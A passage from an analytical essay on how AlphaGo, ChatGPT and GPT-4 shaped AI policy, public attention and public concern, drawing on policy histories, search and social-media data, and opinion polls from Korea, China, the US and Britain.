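Polls and debates may not show how much influence argument had. If Kingdon is right that a policy window favours whoever has a proposal ready, eight years of argument could have determined what governments did after November 2022, even if it had changed very little by then.

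Some proposals were already in print. In 2016 the legal scholar Matthew Scherer proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe and a law that would make the sellers of uncertified ones strictly liable for harm. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors called for outside audits, for teams that try to make a system misbehave before its release, and for developers to share incident reports. In 2021 Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, by then a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments should build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do.

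There were also people ready to promote such ideas. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists (who try to work out how to do the most good) and students of extinction risk, merged into one community. Web forums and career advice brought in recruits, while forecasting, technical research and prize competitions produced the community's claims about AI. Members then took jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they could keep shaping the debate. Ahmed and colleagues are wary of this influence, which makes their evidence that it existed more useful. Jason Matheny, for example, moved quickly between such institutions, from founding director of CSET in 2019 to the White House in 2021 and head of the RAND Corporation in 2022.

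The best-known reporting on the network is a Politico investigation from October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). It found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Many came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find one- or two-year placements in places such as Senate offices and the Defense Department, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon $2.9 million in seed funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. In September 2023, Laurie Clarke had reported, also for Politico, that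 people with ties to effective altruism were shaping British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's plans for AI.

Critics call this capture. Bordelon reported that the network was pressing policymakers to prioritise the risk of an AI apocalypse, which could crowd out other worries and benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network. Open Philanthropy had been an early backer of OpenAI. The researcher Deborah Raji particularly objected to proposals to require developers to have a licence. *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, an article in the right-wing magazine The New American, relays her remarks from Politico that only a few companies could meet the requirements. On that argument, licensing would entrench the companies that were already ahead.

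Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. He said its founders had run the fellowship as consultants to the foundation only until they could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows directly. He also denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Horizon argues that legislators struggle to keep up with technology and need people who understand it.

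In a summary of the investigation for Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) wrote that the foundation was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" seems too strong, since Open Philanthropy had openly advertised a technology policy fellowship in 2021. Raji's point about licences is harder to dismiss, because a rule can be sincerely meant and still protect the biggest companies. But the charge of capture implies that argument, with enough money behind it, had put people where policy gets written.

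It is less clear how much influence those people had, since someone can work in a senator's office without influencing a bill. By October 2023, many offices also wanted someone who could explain ChatGPT, so the leap may have created much of the demand for the fellows the earlier movement had trained.

The policies of 2023 can help test the two readings. If argument had had no effect, they should look improvised, with officials reacting to chatbots' obvious faults, such as false answers and essays that students hadn't written, or adopting whatever the companies they consulted suggested. If argument had influenced the policies, they should resemble Scherer's certification, Brundage's outside testing or Whittlestone and Clark's government monitoring, and some of the drafters should come from the organisations that had promoted those ideas. Only a specific resemblance to something published before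 30 November 2022 should count, because researchers had by then proposed so many measures that almost any policy would loosely match one. Rules about bias and privacy would suggest the influence of the ethicists in Schiff's documents more than that of Bostrom. Even if the match were close, the leaps would still help explain why governments took up in 2023 ideas they could have read in 2020.

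## What did AlphaGo change?

Governments had responded to one leap in AI before ChatGPT, mostly by spending money. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol. People couldn't use AlphaGo themselves, so any effect it had came from their watching the match or hearing about it.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. The rules are simple, but a computer can't win by checking every possible continuation. With b legal moves per turn and d turns in a game, there are roughly bᵈ possible games. Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, gives the usual estimates:

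chess: 35⁸⁰, or about 10¹²⁴

Go: 250¹⁵⁰, or about 10³⁶⁰

Chess programs looked some moves ahead and added up the value of the pieces. This method fails in Go because a stone's value depends on the position around it, and strong players judge that value largely by feel. AlphaGo used neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. One network suggested moves a good player might consider and another estimated who was winning, so AlphaGo had to search only the promising sequences of moves. It learned first from human games and then by playing against itself.

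### How early was the win?

In 1997, the year a computer beat the world chess champion, the astrophysicist and Go player Piet Hut guessed that it might take another hundred years for a computer to do the same in Go, as Smithsonian Magazine recalled after AlphaGo's success. Bostrom came much closer in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he noted that Go programs had been gaining about one amateur rank a year and at that rate might beat the world champion in about a decade.

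On 27 January 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none the previous October. Francesca Rossi, an AI scientist at IBM, told Conn that researchers "did not expect this to happen so soon". Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said many experts had not expected it for at least another ten years. Yudkowsky treated the result as a sign that advanced AI might be near, and said Deep Blue's chess victory had not been one.

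For people who followed the field, much of the surprise came in January, six weeks before the match against Lee. Lee was a far stronger player than Fan, and some of the experts quoted in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* still thought he might win. But on 8 March, the day before the first game, forecasters on two public prediction sites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning. Anyone who looks for changes in expert opinion only after the March match will miss any that happened in January.

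The claim that the win came ten years early is also a little weak. Most experts were surprised, but in 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go programs' strength and predicted that they would overtake the best humans in about four years, which was only one year off. Some of AlphaGo's advantage came from hardware, since it ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan.

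### The match

Lee, who had won 18 world titles, predicted he would win in a landslide. They played five games in Seoul between 9 and 15 March, and AlphaGo won all but the fourth.

The best-remembered moment was AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, which professional commentators at first took for a mistake. Hassabis (2026), DeepMind's chief executive, writes in his retrospective *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Google put the odds of a human choosing the move at 1 in 10,000. Lee's move 78, in the game he won, got less attention, though Google gave it the same odds. Lee said that move 37 changed his mind about the program, and Google DeepMind quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

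Hassabis puts the audience at over 200 million, but in March 2016 Google reported that tens of millions of people in China had watched live streams, and that a hashtag about the match had drawn 200 million page views on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Hassabis's figure may include television. Either way, the audience was enormous for a board game, and much of it was in East Asia, where people play Go and knew who Lee was. Google also noted a jump in US searches for Go rules and Go boards, which suggests that at least some of the new attention went to the game and had little to do with AI.

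### South Korea

President Park Geun-hye announced her government's response on 17 March, two days after the final game. The state would spend 1 trillion won on AI research over five years, according to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*. It would also support a research centre that several private companies were setting up near Seoul. In remarks reprinted in Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*, Park said Korean society was "ironically lucky" because the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI "before it is too late".

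The president named AlphaGo as her reason within the week, which is unusually clear evidence that a leap moved a government. But two days is very little time to design a five-year programme and recruit several companies, so at least part of the plan probably existed already, as Kingdon's theory would lead us to expect. AlphaGo may have influenced when the government announced the programme, and perhaps how large it was, more than what it contained.

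Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, said in a report carried by the NZ Herald that investing in AI had become a popular government catchphrase since the match, and that officials "didn't pay much attention" before it. The interest lasted beyond the news coverage, and on 27 December 2016 several ministries jointly issued a long-term plan for an "intelligent information society". Sung and Hwang's *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies* (2017) says that the match had made AI and the "fourth industrial revolution" familiar terms to ordinary Koreans.

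The accompanying worry was largely about competition. An extract from the journal *Nature* in Behind the Black's *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research* describes public concern about what AI could do, alongside headlines warning that the country was falling behind in a crucial industry. Government spending was an obvious remedy only for the second concern. Some academics complained that the money would go to industry.

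### Was it China's Sputnik moment?

In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the 19-year-old Chinese player then ranked first in the world, by three games to none. Two months later China's State Council, the central government's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It called for the core AI industry to produce 150 billion yuan a year by 2020, roughly ten times its estimated output in 2017, and 1 trillion by 2030.

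Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor who once ran Google's business in China, connects the two in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), which calls Ke's defeat China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 set off a surge of American spending on science and space. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the comparison requires two discoveries at once, because Sputnik showed Americans both that rocketry was critical and that they were behind in it. But the think tank applies the label to Lee Sedol's defeat in 2016, more than a year before the match in Kai-Fu Lee's account. Commentators later reversed the comparison and applied it to DeepSeek R1, with America as the country caught off guard.

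There is evidence for the 2016 version, much of it in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), an Oxford study based on Chinese sources. Two professors who advised on the State Council's plan called AlphaGo's success a Sputnik moment and said it immediately made officials reconsider their AI strategy. Searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, had their biggest spike of 2016 right after AlphaGo's victory. In April 2016, participants from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission, which controls the armed forces, attended a workshop on what the match meant for military command.

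The case for 2017 is weaker. Two months is a short time in which to write a national strategy that 15 government offices would have to carry out. Ding also notes that the government banned Chinese outlets from covering the Ke Jie match, perhaps to spare national pride, so it could hardly have been the public jolt that Sputnik was. And by then AI had been moving up the list of priorities for more than a year:

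| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2006 | A long-term science plan funds 16 "megaprojects" and sets a goal of home-grown innovation |
| 2014 | The Pentagon announces a strategy that relies on new military technology; China's armed forces respond by investing more in AI |
| 2015 | China launches the "Internet Plus" and "Made in China 2025" programmes |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April 2016 | Three Chinese ministries and agencies publish a robotics plan |
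| July 2016 | China announces 15 new megaprojects, none of them for AI |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes the first of three reports on AI; Baidu searches for AI spike again |
| February 2017 | China adds AI as the sixteenth megaproject |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| June 2017 | The city of Tianjin announces a $5 billion AI fund |
| July 2017 | The State Council publishes its AI plan |

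In July 2016, four months after AlphaGo's victory, the Chinese government chose 15 scientific priorities, including neuroscience and quantum communication, and left out AI. This is hard to square with the claim that the match was a Sputnik moment, though officials may have settled most of the list beforehand, so the omission doesn't prove that AlphaGo left them unmoved. The government added AI only after the Obama administration had begun publishing its reports, which may have mattered at least as much as the match.

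The reports covered AI policy, government research and the effects of automation on the economy. Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese military, says in Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* that they got more attention in China than in the United States. Readers in China took them as a sign that Washington was about to launch a major national strategy. In the same article, Ding says some Chinese policymakers thought the Americans were much further ahead in planning for AI. His study also mentions analysts who found similarities between the reports and the State Council's plan.

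Ding acknowledges that this explanation could be "mirror-imaging", in which analysts assume that another country interprets events as they would. The same suspicion applies to the Sputnik comparison, which draws on American history and is obviously useful to anyone who wants a bigger American research budget. The Council on Foreign Relations article itself calls for a surge of funding. Judging by the dates, AlphaGo probably gave Chinese officials a vivid reason to speed up a policy that was already developing, while American planning influenced its form.

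Little evidence connects AlphaGo with US policy. The first White House report on AI came out seven months after the match, but progress in image recognition, speech recognition and self-driving cars had given officials plenty of other reasons to write one.

### Did it make people more worried?

Some people were upset. In the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal*, the Go correspondent of a leading Korean newspaper said of the evening after a defeat, "Last night was very gloomy. Many people drank alcohol." A Korean headline at the time referred to the "horrifying evolution" of AI. In China, a science journal's article on the match, *人机对战再掀人工智能热议* (2016), described a wave of worry about whether machines would defeat human intelligence altogether. Conn (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Fears*, cites news reports that many South Koreans had become more afraid of AI.

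There is too little polling to show whether public opinion changed as these impressions suggest. Conn also cites a British Science Association survey in which 36% of the public feared that AI would destroy humanity and 60% that it would take over jobs. That survey came out in the week the match ended, so the pollsters must have collected most or all of the answers before the result. On 18 March YouGov told 5,018 British adults about AlphaGo's win and asked whether they were more excited or afraid about AI's future. They split almost evenly into three groups, none larger than 37%. The question reminded all of them of the match, and without an earlier poll that used the same wording, we can't tell whether the split was new.

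Newspaper coverage offers a longer record. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) analysed more than 8,000 paragraphs about AI or robots published in the *New York Times* between January 1986 and May 2016. Paid workers labelled each paragraph for optimism or pessimism and for particular hopes and fears. Coverage of AI began rising steeply in late 2009. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. The share of AI articles that mentioned humans losing control of the machines had more than tripled since the 1980s.

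The data stop about two months after the match, so they are mainly useful as a baseline. They show that fear of losing control was growing before AlphaGo could have caused it. Fast and Horvitz found a similar trend in Reddit posts, using data that ended in 2015. One of their examples from the *Times*, also from 2015, explains why Musk and Hawking were worried. The warnings had at least reached the newspapers, though parliaments had barely noticed them. However, there were only 231 mentions of lost control in thirty years, and the researchers counted a mention if just one of three workers saw it.

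It is also hard to tell whether the match changed expert opinion. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a 2016 survey in which AI researchers put even odds on human-level machines by 2061. Asian respondents expected such machines in 30 years and North Americans in 74. Nobody had asked the same people before the match, so the gap cannot be confidently attributed to AlphaGo, even though its audience was largest in Asia. Eighteen months after the match, Yudkowsky was still arguing that nothing would make the field agree that advanced AI was close.

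### Why money moved and worry mostly didn't

AlphaGo may appear to have affected government spending more than public worry partly because spending was better recorded. Governments publish their budgets, but polls would have almost entirely missed a rise in fear that lasted from March to May 2016. We can therefore be more confident about how officials responded than about how the Korean public did.

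The match was presented as a contest, which helps explain how officials responded. The press billed it as man against machine, and South Koreans also saw a national hero facing a foreign company. Countries that lose a contest usually decide to try harder. Ding suggests that Chinese leaders came to link AI with national prestige, and Park feared being too late. In terms of Tan's model, the match made the prize look bigger or nearer but didn't make a catastrophe look any worse.

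The lack of access probably mattered more for the public. Someone who tried ChatGPT could ask it to do part of their own work. Someone watching move 37 learned that a machine was brilliant at Go, but still had to work out what that meant for their job or safety. Rossi made the connection at once, pointing out that DeepMind's techniques seemed general enough to use outside games, but she was a specialist. Lack of access can't be the whole explanation, because Three Mile Island frightened millions of people who had never been near a reactor, although they already knew that nuclear technology could kill them.

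Ministers also had far more practical proposals for funding AI than for making it safe. Research ministries and technology companies can always suggest a new institute, but in March 2016 the best-known request from people worried about AI was still an open letter asking for more research. The Asilomar principles came ten months later. AlphaGo's makers did not present it as a reason for alarm either. In its post about the result, Google talked about climate change and medical diagnosis, and said a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities was still a long way off.

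## How fast did attention to AI rise after ChatGPT and GPT-4?

The Swiss bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 57 million users by the end of December 2022, a month after its launch, and about 100 million by the end of January, according to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023). *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reports that UBS used data from Similarweb, which measures web traffic. Similarweb counted about 13 million visitors a day in January, more than twice December's level. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million users, and Instagram two and a half years.

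Monthly totals include people who visited once out of curiosity, and they probably made up much of the early surge. Regular use grew more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, it took almost two years for 10% of Americans to be using ChatGPT every week, then only about six more months for that share to reach 30%.

### Searches, tweets and headlines

Google Trends doesn't show total searches, so Stewart (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, compared searches for AI with searches for familiar things. Between ChatGPT's launch and late February 2023, Americans searched for ChatGPT more than for Taylor Swift, but only about a third as often as for Wordle. Their searches for OpenAI rose about fifteenfold, to roughly the level of Samsung. Worldwide, searches about AI roughly tripled, from about the level of searches about dinosaurs to that of searches about birds. But Stewart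 measured this rise from July 2022, when OpenAI released a test version of its image generator, DALL·E 2, so ChatGPT may not explain all of it.

*Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023) dates the change more precisely by counting how many people used the hashtags #AI or #ArtificialIntelligence in English each week, in a random 10% of all tweets from May 2020 to April 2023. The number stayed flat until about December 2022 and then rose quickly. Google searches for AI followed the same pattern, both in the United States and worldwide. Image generators had attracted many enthusiasts earlier in 2022 without visibly raising the total, which strengthens the case that ChatGPT made the difference. Hashtags are a rough measure, though, because most people who try a chatbot don't tag their posts, and some of the new posts came from people promoting cryptocurrencies.

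Miyazaki and colleagues also collected about three million English tweets that named particular AI tools, after removing retweets and accounts that looked automated. For news coverage, Karanouh (2023), in *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges*, gathered 10,902 headlines on AI or ChatGPT from 100 popular outlets, mostly American and European, between 23 November 2022 and 29 March 2023. Dividing their totals by the number of days gives these averages:

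| What they counted | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines about AI or ChatGPT | 23–30 November 2022 | 22 |
| Headlines about AI or ChatGPT | December 2022 | 24 |
| Headlines about AI or ChatGPT | February 2023 | 97 |
| Tweets naming GPT-3 | 11 June 2020 – 26 March 2023 | 230 |
| Tweets naming ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 – 26 March 2023 | 15,000 |
| Tweets naming GPT-4 | 14–26 March 2023 | 18,900 |

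In December, while ChatGPT was gaining tens of millions of users, these outlets published hardly more headlines about AI than in the last week of November. By February they were publishing four times as many. Karanouh suggests that a run of product launches contributed, including Microsoft's new version of Bing in early February. So people seem to have heard about ChatGPT mostly from each other or from social media before newspapers covered it heavily. However, the baseline is only about a week long, and the company that supplied the headlines doesn't disclose how it picks its top 100 outlets.

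GPT-3, which only developers could try, drew fewer tweets in almost three years than GPT-4 did in 13 days. But by March 2023, ChatGPT had already created an audience for GPT-4.

### What GPT-4 added

Attention was already rising steeply when OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, so its own effect is hard to measure. GPT-4 drew more tweets per day in its launch fortnight than ChatGPT had averaged over four months, but daily counts are usually higher around a launch. Google searches for "AI" rose from about 17 million in January to 42 million in May, and in July 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Searches Rocket to the Highest Point in History* (2023) reported a record. Microsoft also opened Bing Chat and Google released its chatbot Bard over those months, so GPT-4 was one of several reasons to search.

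The most direct before-and-after comparison comes from China. In *Last Week with ChatGPT*, Tian, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 145,219 Weibo posts about ChatGPT from 30 November 2022 to 4 May 2023. The average rose from about 860 posts a day before GPT-4's release to 1,070 after it, partly because the second period includes posts found with two extra search terms for Microsoft products. Without those posts, the later average is about 1,010, a rise of 17%, which is small compared with the rise after ChatGPT's launch.

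Tian and colleagues then used a language model to label each post positive, neutral or negative. They conclude that attitudes tended to improve after GPT-4, and in posts about education they did:

- In posts about exams and cheating, the negative share fell from 41.9% to 23.7%.
- In posts about help with homework, the positive share rose from 4.7% to 17.9%, while the negative share hardly moved.

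Sentiment in posts about AI in general changed differently. Before GPT-4, 18.4% of these posts were negative and 7.6% were positive. Afterwards a smaller share were neutral, and the published test statistics imply that the negative share rose by about three percentage points and the positive share by about two. The word "safe" also became more common. People on Weibo may have been getting used to ChatGPT as a study aid while becoming slightly more uneasy about the technology behind it.

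GPT-4 may not have caused either change. Baidu released its chatbot Ernie Bot two days later, and schools were beginning to use software to detect cheating. The Weibo data do show that people can pay close attention to a system they can't easily use. China restricted access to ChatGPT, but Tian and colleagues found about 16 times as many posts per month about it as about Ernie Bot.

### Did people search for danger too?

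Searches about the dangers of AI followed a different pattern from searches for ChatGPT. In February 2023, when ChatGPT was drawing more searches than Taylor Swift, Stewart found that searches about AI alignment were about as rare as searches about colonising the moon. Alignment searches had roughly quadrupled in two years, but he could see no clear effect from ChatGPT.

Searches about existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent, rose sharply only in the spring. By then GPT-4 was out, and several prominent warnings followed it:

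| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| 29 March | Yudkowsky calls in *Time* magazine for AI development to be shut down |
| Early May | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, leaves Google to warn about AI |
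| 30 May | Researchers and company heads sign the one-sentence statement on extinction risk |

News coverage followed a similar pattern. According to *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025), talk of sentient machines and the end of civilisation appeared at intervals after the launch, around events such as the pause letter. ChatGPT set off by far the largest rise in attention to AI, but it seems to have had little effect on searches about catastrophe in its first three months. Those searches rose once prominent people were publicly saying that a catastrophe was possible. GPT-4 may have prompted some of them to speak, but on this evidence the leap in capability alone didn't lead the public to search for AI's dangers.

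The rise in attention was small. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters and the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press was covering suicides linked to chatbots.

Google scales each graph to its own highest point, so even a tiny rise can look like a big peak, and the surge of spring 2023 could still be real. The result also suits the argument of Trippenbach and colleagues, who want campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. Still, a news story about identifiable victims got people searching for regulation when the famous releases and letters had not.

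### Curiosity, use or worry?

Of the big numbers, those for product searches mostly have nothing to do with concern about AI. Someone who types "ChatGPT" into Google may just want to open the website. *Google Trends Analysis of AI, Sports and More in the United States* finds that only YouTube and American football draw more searches than AI, but it counts the most popular AI search terms, which would include searches by people trying to open a chatbot.

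People's use of ChatGPT also suggests play and work more than alarm. Miyazaki and colleagues extracted 93,623 prompts from screenshots users had posted on Twitter. The largest group they could identify was about Covid vaccines, followed by requests for rap lyrics and translations. People post screenshots they find funny or striking, so these prompts aren't typical of ordinary use. But OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, based on 1.5 million conversations, also found mostly everyday tasks, such as looking for information and practical guidance.

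In another test, Miyazaki and colleagues followed 3,000 Twitter users for 60 days before and after each one first mentioned an AI tool. Afterwards more of them posted about AI, but the tone of those posts didn't change overall.

Only a few search terms are much use for measuring worry about AI, and researchers often leave them out. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026), a statistical model of the public response to AI, uses 20 search terms, of which perhaps five suggest concern: "deepfake", "AI ethics", "AI bias", "AI regulation" and "AI surveillance". None mentions danger or extinction. Even these five are ambiguous, since a law student might search for "AI regulation" to write an essay.

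Searches for a term like "AI extinction" would also be few compared with searches for ChatGPT, which were themselves a small share of all searches. *The Emerging AI Divide in the United States* (Daepp and Counts, 2024) analysed billions of American searches on Bing from December 2022 to May 2023. At the median, about 6.2 in every 10,000 mentioned ChatGPT. The rate was about 7.7 in the counties with the most college graduates and 2.8 in those with the fewest, so the surge in interest was uneven across the country.

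The same imbalance appears in what people wrote. A search for "moral ethics" produced 333 of the Weibo posts, about 0.2%. In the 7,989 headlines left after Karanouh removed duplicates and irrelevant items, "stock" appeared 396 times, "job" 172, "ethic" 52 and "bias" 36.

London Loves Business' *“Is ChatGPT Safe?” Google searches up 614%* (2023) reported on 30 March that searches for that question had "skyrocketed" since 16 March as people worried about AI and their future. The figure came from a cryptocurrency education website, and the article didn't give the number of searches, so the increase may have been small. A 614% rise would take a term from 10 searches to about 71. People could just as well have been asking whether it was safe to paste in a work email, rather than worrying about the future. 24/7 Wall St. noted that Apple, Samsung and other companies had banned or restricted ChatGPT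 because of concerns about the data OpenAI stores.

Search data are therefore poor evidence that ChatGPT frightened people, and equally poor evidence that it didn't, since a worried person may read the news, talk to a colleague or try the chatbot without ever searching for "AI risk".

### How long it lasted

General attention to AI persisted, although Downs's cycle would suggest a decline. The article on ChatGPT was the most read on English Wikipedia in 2023, with 49.5 million views, according to Fortune (2023). *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues) found that around 10% of the world's adults used the chatbot by July 2025.

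Growth slowed for a while. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reports that ChatGPT's monthly users increased by only 5% between August and November 2025, against about 30% for Google's Gemini. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion users by early 2026 but did not announce passing that mark until around the start of August, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By late September it reported 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). Use on that scale is closer to habit than to the excitement Downs described, since people can keep using something long after they stop finding it remarkable.

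Attention to AI's dangers fits his cycle better, at least at first. Searches about existential risk had fallen back from their spring peak by the end of 2023. By 2025 searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" were growing steadily, though their volumes are so small that the data can behave oddly. According to *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, both jumped on 5 June 2025, stayed high until 1 August and dropped back to their earlier trend the next day. The jump came a month too early to be a response to the July posts in which Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler. One reader suggested that the cause was a European Commission consultation on high-risk AI that opened on 6 June, but that doesn't explain the sudden end. The abrupt start and end may reflect a change in how Google counts searches.

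## Did public concern rise along with attention?

Concern about AI rose in 2023, but months later than attention did. Surveys from the first weeks after ChatGPT's launch show little new worry that can be traced to it. Researchers found a good deal more the following summer, after GPT-4, the pause letter and the statement on extinction risk had come out.

### The first two months

The most useful American series begins a year before ChatGPT's release. Pew Research Center (2022) surveyed 10,260 adults on 1–7 November 2021 and asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence computer programs in daily life" made them feel. 37% were more concerned than excited, 18% more excited than concerned, and 45% equally concerned and excited.

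Pew asked the question again, of 11,004 people, on 12–18 December 2022, about two weeks after the launch. Of these, 38% were more concerned, 15% were more excited and 46% felt both equally. Pew's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* describes these views as "about the same" as the year before. The wording had changed slightly, as the questionnaire notes (Pew Research Center, 2023), but the change could have hidden a real rise only by lowering reported concern by about the same amount, which seems unlikely.

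So ChatGPT did not alarm Americans immediately. We can't conclude much more from the December figure, because many of them had probably not come across the chatbot yet. Only 26% said they had heard a lot about AI, and newspapers had barely increased their coverage. A survey by the polling company Ipsos gives a similar baseline. Across 34 countries, 27% of people thought a rogue AI program was likely to cause problems around the world in 2023, virtually the same as a year earlier (World Economic Forum, 2023). People presumably answered around the end of 2022, since the survey asked for predictions about 2023.

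By late January 2023, ChatGPT was better known. Monmouth University telephoned 805 Americans on 26–30 January, and 60% had heard of products like it. Monmouth also repeated questions from its poll of 1,005 people on 30 March–2 April 2015, including how worried they were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". The share who were very or somewhat worried rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in 2023, and the share who were very worried rose from 16% to 25%.

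The other answers hardly changed. In 2015, 72% expected thinking machines to hurt jobs and the economy, and in 2023, 73% did. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good went from 42% to 41%. When a different polling firm asked that question in 1987, the share was 39%.

The 11-point rise in existential worry is probably real. Monmouth's published margins of error imply a margin of about 6.5 points on the difference, or nearly 8 if weighting widened the 2015 margin as much as it did the 2023 one. But ChatGPT had existed for only two of the 94 months between the polls, which also included AlphaGo and GPT-3. Worry was about equally common among people who had followed AI news closely and people who hadn't. It also grew least among people under 35, whose awareness of AI had grown most. Worry in that group rose from 42% to 46%, compared with a rise from 49% to 61% among those aged 55 and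 over. The age groups are small, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that ChatGPT frightened the people who noticed it.

### By the summer of 2023

Concern had clearly risen by Pew's next survey, of 11,201 people from 31 July to 6 August 2023. *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that 52% were more concerned than excited, up 14 points from December, while 10% were more excited than concerned. The share with evenly mixed feelings fell by 10 points, so on balance most of the new concern came from people who had been ambivalent. A Pew researcher quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Pew Finds More Americans Worried About AI Than Excited by It* called the rise in concern "a notable shift in public opinion".

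Concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot about AI and by 19 points among those who had heard a little. The share of Americans who had heard a lot also grew, from 26% in December to 33%, but that group was less concerned than those who had heard a little, so growing awareness can't by itself explain the rise.

Ipsos found a similar rise internationally. *AI is making the world more nervous* reports that in May and June 2023, 52% of people across 31 countries agreed that products and services using AI made them nervous, up from 39% across 28 countries in an earlier Ipsos report, *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries’ level of economic development*. In the 24 countries surveyed both times, the average rise was 12 points. Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* gives 13 points and labels the earlier survey "2022", which makes the change look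 like it happened in a single year. Ipsos collected those answers in November and December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT was released.

The Stanford AI Index breakdown shows that nervousness rose in all 24 countries, by 24 points in Italy, 19 in France and 11 in the United States, but by only 3 in Japan and 1 in South Africa. ChatGPT reached most of these countries at about the same time, so local news and politics must have strongly influenced the size of the increase. The share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products also rose, from 52% to 54%, so people had not turned against AI altogether.

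In Britain, the share of people who named "robots/artificial intelligence" as a likely cause of human extinction rose from 5% in 2016 and 7% in February 2022 to 17% in 2023 (YouGov, 2023). Respondents could choose up to three causes, and nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%) were still well ahead. YouGov ran the 2023 poll on 31 May and 1 June (Field, 2023, *Likelihood of various human extinction events*). The statement on extinction risk had come out the day before the poll began, and newspapers had covered it widely.

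Answers to this question can change quickly with the news. After Russia invaded Ukraine in early 2022, the share choosing nuclear war in YouGov's polling rose from 43% to 61%. By June 2023 it had fallen part of the way back.

Support for government planning against threats from AI had been growing for longer, from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023. Almost half of the increase came before ChatGPT. In January 2022, YouGov noted that support for planning had grown more for AI than for any other threat on its list.

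The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, surveyed 1,232 American adults in late 2021 and another 1,169 between April and June 2023. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Concern over AI increasing since emergence of ChatGPT*, the second group saw AI as more of a threat, was more willing to ban technologies that might make it sentient (able to feel), and expected sentient AI sooner. ChatGPT is only one possible reason for the change, because in 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine made news by suggesting that existing systems might already be sentient.

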